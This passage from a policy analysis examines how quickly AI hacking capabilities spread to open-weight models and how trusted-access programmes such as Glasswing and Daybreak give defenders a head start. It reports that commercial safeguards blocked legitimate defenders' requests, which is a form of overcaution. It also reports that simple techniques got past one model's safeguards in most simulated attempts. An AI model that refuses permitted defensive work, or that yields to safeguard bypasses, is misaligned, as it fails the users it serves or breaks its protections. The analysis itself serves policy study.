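| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 5 months |

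It isn't clear whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than ability in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it does, since they show an average lag in general ability of only four months between January and May 2026. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. A policy that works only if the lag is six months rather than four should not rest on any one of these numbers.

Models behind the frontier can also become more dangerous while their lag stays about the same. In 2025, a model six months behind the frontier could write very few working exploits. By December 2026, a model five months behind could do what Mythos 5 did in June.

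Most of these estimates count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the capability for some time. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that similarly capable models had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. That was 25 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 31 weeks after its staff began using it. A rule that applied at the first positive test could have been in force during those extra six weeks.

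Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free competitor. Lee and Barry's index suggests that GLM-5.3 may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, if their six-to-seven-month lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public by early November, so the buffer for this level of hacking lasted between five and seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement in April.

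### What shortens the lag, and what lengthens it

Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without a new base model. According to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after the long and expensive first stage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities and came third behind them at developing exploits. A regulator watching for large new training runs might have had no warning of these gains.

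Distillation is another shortcut, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of using it to copy Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the accusation to the odd results of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind on Raschka's general index but much further behind at writing exploits. Distillation could explain the difference, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards and limited release delay rivals most in the skills that matter most, such as writing exploits. The effect can't be very strong, though, since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 within months.

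Governments can lengthen the delay. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Two extra months would be useful, but the delay would still be temporary.

A rival may also limit release voluntarily. Axios reported that Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By late September the model was generally available, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Running an open-weight model is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

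### What a head start is worth

The number of systems that defenders can repair before a capability becomes common is:

Systems repaired = monthly repair rate × (lag − wait for the trigger − wait for access)

Suppose 10,000 hospitals, utilities and councils run software with flaws that a new model can find and exploit. The developer first finds this ability in testing and plans to release the model three months later. An open-weight model will be able to do the same seven months after the test. Once a trigger fires, the developer needs two months to vet defenders and give them access, after which they repair 1,000 systems a month. Under a release-based rule, the trigger fires only at the planned release, when the rule restricts the model to vetted defenders. The seven-month lag is at the long end of recent estimates for hacking, and the other numbers are invented.

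| | Trigger at first positive test | Trigger at planned release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Month 0 | Month 3 |
| Defenders get access | Month 2 | Month 5 |
| Time for repairs before month 7 | 5 months | 2 months |
| Systems repaired by month 7 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Systems still exposed | 5,000 | 8,000 |

The release trigger, which comes later, leaves 60% more systems exposed when the capability becomes common. If repairs continue at the same rate, the last system is safe in month 12 under the capability trigger and in month 15 under the release trigger. Total exposure after month 7 is then about 12,500 system-months under the capability trigger and 32,000 under the release trigger.

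A shorter lag makes the choice of trigger more important. If the open-weight model arrived after four months, defenders could still make 2,000 repairs under the capability trigger, but none under the release trigger, which would give them access a month after attackers got it.

The benefits of delay and resilience also depend on each other. In the example, one more month of delay lets defenders repair 1,000 more systems. If they could repair only 100 a month, the extra month would still postpone the attacks, which has some value, but almost as many systems would still be vulnerable when they came. Under the capability trigger, doubling the repair rate to 2,000 a month would protect all 10,000 systems in time. No likely extension of the lag would achieve that at the original rate.

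Organisations are often slow to patch their systems. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. About half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about half feared interrupting operations. An organisation that patches once a year probably won't benefit from a seven-month buffer without help.

The example also treats every system as equally important, but defenders can start with hospitals and power stations, or with one widely used program whose repair protects thousands of organisations. However, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before the fix reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

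### The case against extraordinary intervention

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to buy only a few months, and they worry about what governments will do after that. A government that relies on keeping capabilities scarce would have to control open-weight models as well as closed ones, probably through licences. It might then want to approve every new release or restrict where researchers can move. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

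They call a government measure extraordinary to the degree that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that make a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure with some of these features can still be justified, but each one raises the standard it has to meet.

A capability trigger can pass this test. A law requiring developers to report when a model tests positive for hacking ability would act before any harm, but it would place little burden on them and would have gone through a legislature. An executive order banning the same model would have all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing before release, under voluntary agreements with companies, as a fairly mild measure. They think that, if done well, it could shift the balance towards defenders by giving them more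 time.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide their communications, so it imposed export controls, proposed a back door for its own use and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions. Encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking, which the controls might have held back.

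After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

The encryption case is good evidence that software spreads despite controls and that the government can badly underestimate a technology's benefits. It is weaker evidence against a delay of a few months. The encryption controls had no end date, whereas a limit tied to an adaptation buffer loses its purpose when a rival model appears. Encryption is also mainly protective, while a model that writes exploits helps attackers directly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a contrasting case, in which the country accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

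They would rather spend the effort on resilience. For computer security, they want more bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and want them to cover more than technology companies' products. They also want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Trusted experts would then look for gaps in those controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

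Most of these measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen or foreign one, and some work against attackers who use no AI. A limit on release works only against attackers who would have used the restricted model. It also depends on a single barrier, the scarcity of capable models. If a technical breakthrough made such models much cheaper to train, a country that had relied on scarcity would lose its protection all at once.

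### Thompson's case, and the weakness of resilience

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Derek Thompson argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to foresee from earlier technologies. He considers AI especially abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that the government may need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He does not specify these regulations, so when Kapoor and Narayanan warn about licensing and open-weight models, they are partly responding to policies he has not proposed.

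Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not trained specifically for hacking, supports his point about emergence. Resilience programmes have to prepare at least partly for particular dangers, and they can't buy the right equipment for a danger nobody expects. His argument is also stronger for biology than for hacking, because recovering from attacks and learning from them is a reasonable plan when each attack is survivable but a bad plan for a pandemic.

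Past adaptation has been slow, too. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter companion to Bernardi and colleagues' paper, uses road safety as an encouraging precedent. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving brought deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of cars kept growing. But deaths had risen for decades before then, and most of the measures responded to deaths that had already happened. A buffer of five to seven months is too short for learning at that pace.

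Resilience work is also short of money. In April, IAPS urged Congress to restore funding for the centre through which US states and cities share warnings about cyberattacks. The public databases that organisations use to track vulnerabilities had also faced funding problems over the previous year. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislatures to pay for it and many agencies to cooperate, and they don't think the US federal government is good at either. Restriction is tempting because a president acting alone can restrict a company. Kapoor and Narayanan propose repairing the ordinary policy process, which may be the right answer, but the next open-weight model may be released before the repairs are finished.

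Early warning is more valuable because resilience takes a long time to build. A hospital's finance director who won't pay for protection against a hypothetical model may pay for it once a government institute has tested a real one. Poor measurement delays such preparation. In June, when leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Capability tests can help resilience programmes decide when to start and roughly what to repair first. Incident reports provide better evidence of actual harm, but they arrive after the time to prepare has run out.

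Both sides of the debate could cite the events of the autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which people had started calling "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Yet he took reports that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were joining the effort to patch the internet. Disclosures also rise when defenders succeed in finding vulnerabilities, so a rise alone doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

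### What still divides the two sides

By November 2026, the practical disagreement had narrowed. Announcing their new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, although they objected to making the status quo a goal in itself. They also planned regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly for early warning. Toner, who opposes lasting nonproliferation, supports keeping new models private for a while. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that a limit on release can keep a capability scarce for years, or that defenders should learn about a dangerous model only when the public does.

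They still disagree about open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want policy to plan for that. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic, argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that open models protect people too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Open models do help defenders whom no trusted-access programme has accepted, but most hospitals lack the expert engineers that Hugging Face has to run them.

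The other dispute is over what to do if governments do not pay for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that politicians who neglect it now will resort to harsher and less effective controls later. Someone with Thompson's view can answer that governments should keep the power to block a release while hospitals remain undefended. For hacking, the better option is a short delay combined with much faster repairs, since a delay without repairs mostly postpones the damage. Biological threats are harder to prepare for, because new vaccines and a working system for screening DNA orders may take years. Rivals' lags measured in 2026 are all shorter than that, so either the preparations have to begin well before a model passes the test, or the restrictions have to last longer than rivals are likely to allow.

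## What does trusted access before release give defenders?

Trusted access gives vetted users, usually defenders, a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. It is meant to give defenders a head start, because distributing repairs takes longer than finding flaws. Defenders who get a model on the same day as attackers are therefore at a disadvantage.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing custom in software security, is based on the same reasoning. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, usually 90 days after the discovery or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Before this custom, some researchers published flaws at once, some companies denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result, according to four specialists at the telecoms company Comcast in an article for Aspen Digital, part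 of the Aspen Institute.

Early access to a model is harder to arrange than early disclosure of a flaw. The obvious company to tell about a flaw is the one that can fix it, but a model can find flaws in everyone's software, so its developer has to choose who gets access. Early access is also riskier, because a partner that can search its own code with the model can search other people's code too.

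### Matching access to risk

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has a general scheme for making this choice, which it calls differential access. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes three approaches.

- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them openly available and encourages important defenders to use them.
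- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls who gets them and seeks out the defenders it most wants to reach.
- Deny by Default is for capabilities comparable to those of a state's hackers. Only a few selected defenders get them.

A developer following the scheme first assesses what the model can do, including what outsiders could get it to do with further training or better tools. It then decides what early access should achieve, such as finding flaws in widely used software. Next, it rates possible recipients on how securely they can use the model and how much society depends on them. It chooses one of the three approaches and the technical controls last. The two ratings can conflict. For example, a water company may be vital to its town but have nobody who can keep the access secure.

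The scheme gives some defenders access to the model even under Deny by Default, but it depends on testing the model well before release.

### Project Glasswing: a small, chosen group

Anthropic began close to Deny by Default. On 7 April 2026, it named eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission.

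The main protection was choosing who could use the model. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and causing severe harm.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

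In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders results from Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have the model scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person had to approve each patch, and customers could not ask the model for an exploit. Security companies could build the model into their products on similar terms.

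On 6 October, Anthropic opened a broader Cyber Verification Program, with tiers called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Business customers can apply for any tier, while subscribers on smaller plans can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic says nobody needs approval for ordinary work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws.

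Verification removes only some blocks. Anthropic separates "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, from work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Verified defenders can ask Anthropic to lift blocks on the first kind, but the standard application does not cover the second.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative that runs automated checks on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some verified customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement. If one of those accounts were misused, Anthropic would have less data to examine afterwards.

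### Trusted Access for Cyber: identity checks and tiers

OpenAI's programme bases access on the user's identity. A request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so a filter that checks only the request will block some honest users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the pilot in February as a way to reduce that friction. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named banks and security companies that had joined, and smaller research teams that had received grants.

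By May the programme had three levels, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group, including penetration testers, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less.

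OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw. The standard model declined to write a demonstration exploit, while the version for verified defenders wrote one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with a request to try the exploit on a live server. The safeguards still blocked verified defenders from using the model to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

The programme became part of Daybreak, a wider security initiative. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasts it with Anthropic's tighter restrictions. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research and authorised attacks. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses the riskiest requests. Red provides a differently trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak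 as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as linking several exploits together.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Red users are allowed to do much more, but the model they get is only somewhat more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some exploit tests but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

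Applicants for either tier go through identity checks and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. OpenAI limits them to approved uses and monitors their accounts. Since 1 September, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

The two programmes gave defenders different advantages. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Anthropic released any comparable model to the public. GPT-5.5 had already been public for two weeks when OpenAI described its access levels, so attackers and defenders had the same underlying model, but it refused defenders less often. That advantage lasts only as long as attackers can't bypass the public version's safeguards. Anthropic's programme has moved towards this approach, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different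 safeguards.

### Ten thousand flaws and far fewer known repairs

Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual.

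Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. The detailed figures on repairs come from Anthropic's own, separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, quotes larger numbers from the same day that include flaws of every severity, with 1,596 disclosed and 97 patched.

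The dashboard's later figures, from Anthropic (2026), allow a comparison over five months.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

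In May, Anthropic had attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Timing can't explain the November figures, since even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true position is probably better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing. But maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every additional patch that Anthropic knew of, and the backlog tripled.

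The security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 findings with the just 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) cited the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 fixes are a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in a single browser version. The 37,966 findings are also only candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has yet checked.

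In Garrity's numbers, findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November, equal to more than a fifth of the entries in the public ledger. If most of these are flaws that other people had also found, then separate searches often find the same flaws, and attackers are likely to find many of them too. That would make a long wait for a patch more dangerous.

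He also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two. He took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. A successful programme would produce the same result, because defenders are supposed to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

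### Why repair became the bottleneck

After a model finds a flaw, people have to do several slow jobs before any computer is safer. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design and test a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. Finally, users have to install it. Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers fixed it, but each device stays exposed until it gets the new version.

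Anthropic hired six outside firms to check findings. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through this route, partly because of limited capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the independent check, which left the checking to them. Many maintainers were volunteers already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to Garrity, maintainers of the data-transfer program curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine.

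Repairs went much faster when the organisation that found a flaw owned the code, because it could make the change without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. For these defenders, a good public model and the authority to change the code mattered more than early access to the best model.

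Open-source projects may do better when a report of a flaw comes with a tested patch. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a project called Patch the Planet, in which experts check the model's findings and test patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers. That is about seven accepted patches per project, compared with about one known patch per project in Anthropic's scan. OpenAI chose far fewer projects and gave each more attention, so the difference is weak evidence about the two companies' models. But it suggests that having experts work on patches helps more than reporting more flaws.

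The slowest job limits what a head start can achieve:

Repairs completed = length of head start × the slowest monthly rate among finding, checking, patching and installing

Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month, and maintainers can patch 100. After a five-month head start, defenders know of 5,000 flaws and have patched 500. Doubling the maintainers' capacity would add 500 patches over those five months, while a model that finds ten times as many flaws would add none.

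The order of repairs can matter even more than their number. If 250 of the 5,000 flaws are dangerous and maintainers work through the list at random, they will fix about 25 of the dangerous ones. If they can identify the dangerous ones first, they will fix all 250 with time to spare. One way to identify them is to see which flaws a model can exploit. Writing exploits therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, but public versions of these models block it. This is a good reason to give trusted software makers the less restricted tiers.

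Slow patching also makes the backlog itself a risk, because a thief who stole the details of 4,458 reported but apparently unpatched flaws would not need the model that found them.

### Who has to wait, and who chooses

A hospital with two IT staff was unlikely to be among the first 50 partners. Anthropic's answer is that hospitals run software made by companies that were partners, so one repair by Microsoft protects thousands of hospitals. This works for flaws in widely used products, but it doesn't help with a badly configured network or software that only one organisation uses.

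Hospitals and utilities often cannot stop to install patches, even those from big software makers. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for IAPS, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want these organizations to get help deciding which patches are urgent and what else they can do when patching isn't feasible. They also note that Glasswing does not cover software the US government builds for itself, which only the government can repair.

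Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, to be used over about six months, with priority for water systems, power grids, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. A week later, it promised every verified government body access to Daybreak Blue at half price. However, TNW's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security has the same limit, and TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "Credits are not maintainers".

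Early access is also worth money. A security firm with the best model can offer customers something that a rival without it cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls model access a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new groups when Glasswing grew to about 200. A company left out could not tell whether Anthropic considered it risky, considered it unimportant or had never thought of it.

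The Comcast specialists argue that individual companies should not make these decisions alone, however good their intentions. No single developer knows all the equipment that power stations and phone networks rely on, so whole industries could be missed. They propose a public framework that would answer five questions:

- Who is eligible, and how do they apply?
- What must participants do in return, for example in secure handling and sharing what they learn?
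- In what order do organisations get access, and how quickly does the group grow?
- Who brings the parties together and coordinates them?
- Who sets the rules on use, and what happens to those who break them?

Comcast's staff have an interest in the answer, since the company runs infrastructure that would probably qualify, but their questions are still good. Both programmes opened up eligibility during 2026, as defenders could increasingly apply for published tiers instead of waiting for an invitation. Coordination improved least. Each company still runs its own programme, although the US government influenced who got access. In April, Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this work.

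The process can be public without naming the participants, since attackers could use a list of them to choose targets. Publishing the criteria, the number of applicants and acceptances in each industry, and the reasons for refusals would deal with most suspicion of favouritism.

### Can outsiders check the results?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized Anthropic's May update in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, as one of his readers noted, and had a lot to gain from an impressive story.

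Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal practice, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger of digital fingerprints, like those it published in April. The fingerprints can prove when Anthropic had a finding, but not that the finding is important or that thousands of other findings, still undisclosed, are real.

By November, outsiders could check more. Anthropic was publishing details as the disclosure periods ended, and Garrity could audit the programme largely because the ledger existed. He asked how Anthropic could report that 94.2% of its findings were valid when so many were duplicates. The dashboard defines the figure as covering only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts any real bug as valid, even one that had already been reported or that the maintainer will never fix. The figure therefore measures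 how often the flaws the model reports are real, and is a bad guide to how much useful work the programme did.

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers replied that nobody could be sure of that without the missing data. Schneier had good reason to doubt the claim, because the evidence for a large advance was always stronger for writing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities, but he was too certain that it was false.

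### Leaks, costs and blocked defenders

A restricted model is an attractive target. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that its safety depends on the developer, the developer's contractors and every partner. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview in April had help from someone at a contractor. The risk grows with the number of partners. If each one independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200.

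The developer can close a leaked account once it notices the leak, and hardware keys and monitoring make leaks less likely or shorter. Sharing results instead of access helps more, since a thief can do much less with a stolen login to a scanning tool than with a stolen login to the model. A leak can also do less harm as rivals release similar models, so developers can reasonably admit more partners over time.

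Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimated that Mythos was about 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. They compared relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. Prices have since fallen. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) for Mythos Preview and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2, a better model, costs $8 and $40. Defenders can also use a cheap model for routine scanning and save the expensive one for difficult code. Staff costs are harder to reduce, because faster discovery means an infrastructure operator has to pay for more repairs sooner.

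The last complaint comes from defenders whose own requests are blocked by safeguards. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude in April to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and directed him to a verification form. Hugging Face had a more urgent need during the July attack. Safeguards on commercial models stopped it from using them to investigate, so it turned to GLM-5.2.

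Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), concludes from the Hugging Face case that restrictions hinder defenders. He expects capable attackers to get similar models whatever the rules are, so restrictions will at best delay them and at worst leave defenders behind. His argument is persuasive against filters that treat everyone alike, but weaker against early access, which gives defenders the model first and depends on delaying attackers.

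Verification does little for a company that learns only during an attack that it needs to be verified. Developers could approve hospitals, utilities and incident response firms in advance, and keep an emergency line for everyone else. Until they do, running an open-weight model on the company's own computers is a sensible backup, as it was for Hugging Face.

### Does the model carry over to biology?

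Anthropic has begun a similar programme for biology. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it limited access to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers, according to HLTH (2026). Anthropic later reported that it was working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By late November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

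So far, the programme's main purpose has been to let scientists do work that the public safeguards prevent. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable models block professional work in biology and drug development. Anthropic loosened them in August, but Forkast reported afterwards that questions on virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a less capable model. Trusted access gives a cancer researcher a useful tool back, but the researcher isn't trying to fix anything before attackers can exploit it.

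A head start helps defenders less in biology, where there is seldom anything like a patch and a vaccine may take years. But some defences are quicker, such as the software that companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. One update covers all of a supplier's customers. Giving the people who maintain that software early access to a model would be much like Glasswing. They could use the model to look for orders that the screening would miss, and fix the software before others could use the model.

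Restricting access also does society less harm in biology than in cybersecurity, at least for the most dangerous skills. Millions of programmers need to find bugs, and Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations may need advanced help with security. Far fewer people need help making a virus more transmissible, and most of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. But drug designers and toxicologists ask many questions that would also interest a poisoner, so a broad block affects a large profession.

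Because a single leak could lead to a pandemic, a developer should give people access to the most dangerous biology capabilities more slowly than to hacking capabilities, and should not assume that it can relax the limits after a few months. Deny by Default suits help with pathogens, with priority access for people who build defences, while Manage Access suits ordinary drug research better.

### What would show that early access worked?

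The number of flaws found is the easiest result to publish, but it depends heavily on the search budget. A better measure is the share of serious flaws for which users had installed a patch by the time comparable models became widely available. Models with Mythos-class hacking ability were widely available by 4 November, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days earlier, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported, but it did not know how many users had installed them. On this evidence, either the head start was too short for open-source software or the people who had to use that time had too little help. The partners' own products probably did better, but outsiders need figures on their patching to be sure.

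Successful attacks also provide evidence. When investigators trace a serious attack to a software flaw, they could ask whether anyone with early access had already found it.

| What investigators learn about the flaw | Where the programme fell short |
|---|---|
| Nobody with early access had found it | Too few defenders, or a search that missed it |
| A defender had found it, but no patch existed | Checking and patching |
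| A patch existed, but the victim had not installed it | Distribution |

Many cases in the first row would be a reason to admit more partners, while many in the second or third would be a reason to pay for maintainers and hospital IT staff instead.

The total number of attacks is harder to interpret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, but the attackers mostly used old weaknesses that Glasswing was not designed to repair, and there might have been even more attacks without Glasswing. A fair test needs a comparison group. The organisations that joined in June are a poor comparison for those that joined in April, because Anthropic chose the April organisations for their importance, which probably also made them more frequent targets.

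The next programme could better measure whether access helps defenders. If more qualified hospitals or utilities apply than a developer can take at once, the developer could admit them in random order. It could then compare those with access to those still waiting, looking at how many break-ins they suffer and how long they take to install urgent patches. A lottery would also mean that the developer chooses fewer of the recipients itself.

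## What do laws and company policies use as triggers?

Anthropic and OpenAI set up their access programmes voluntarily and could close them voluntarily. Developers also wrote most of the existing rules for dangerous models, in safety policies that they can revise at any time. Those policies mainly use capability-based triggers. The laws passed since 2024 use training compute to determine which models or developers they cover, then leave companies to define most of the dangerous capabilities.

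### Three company policies

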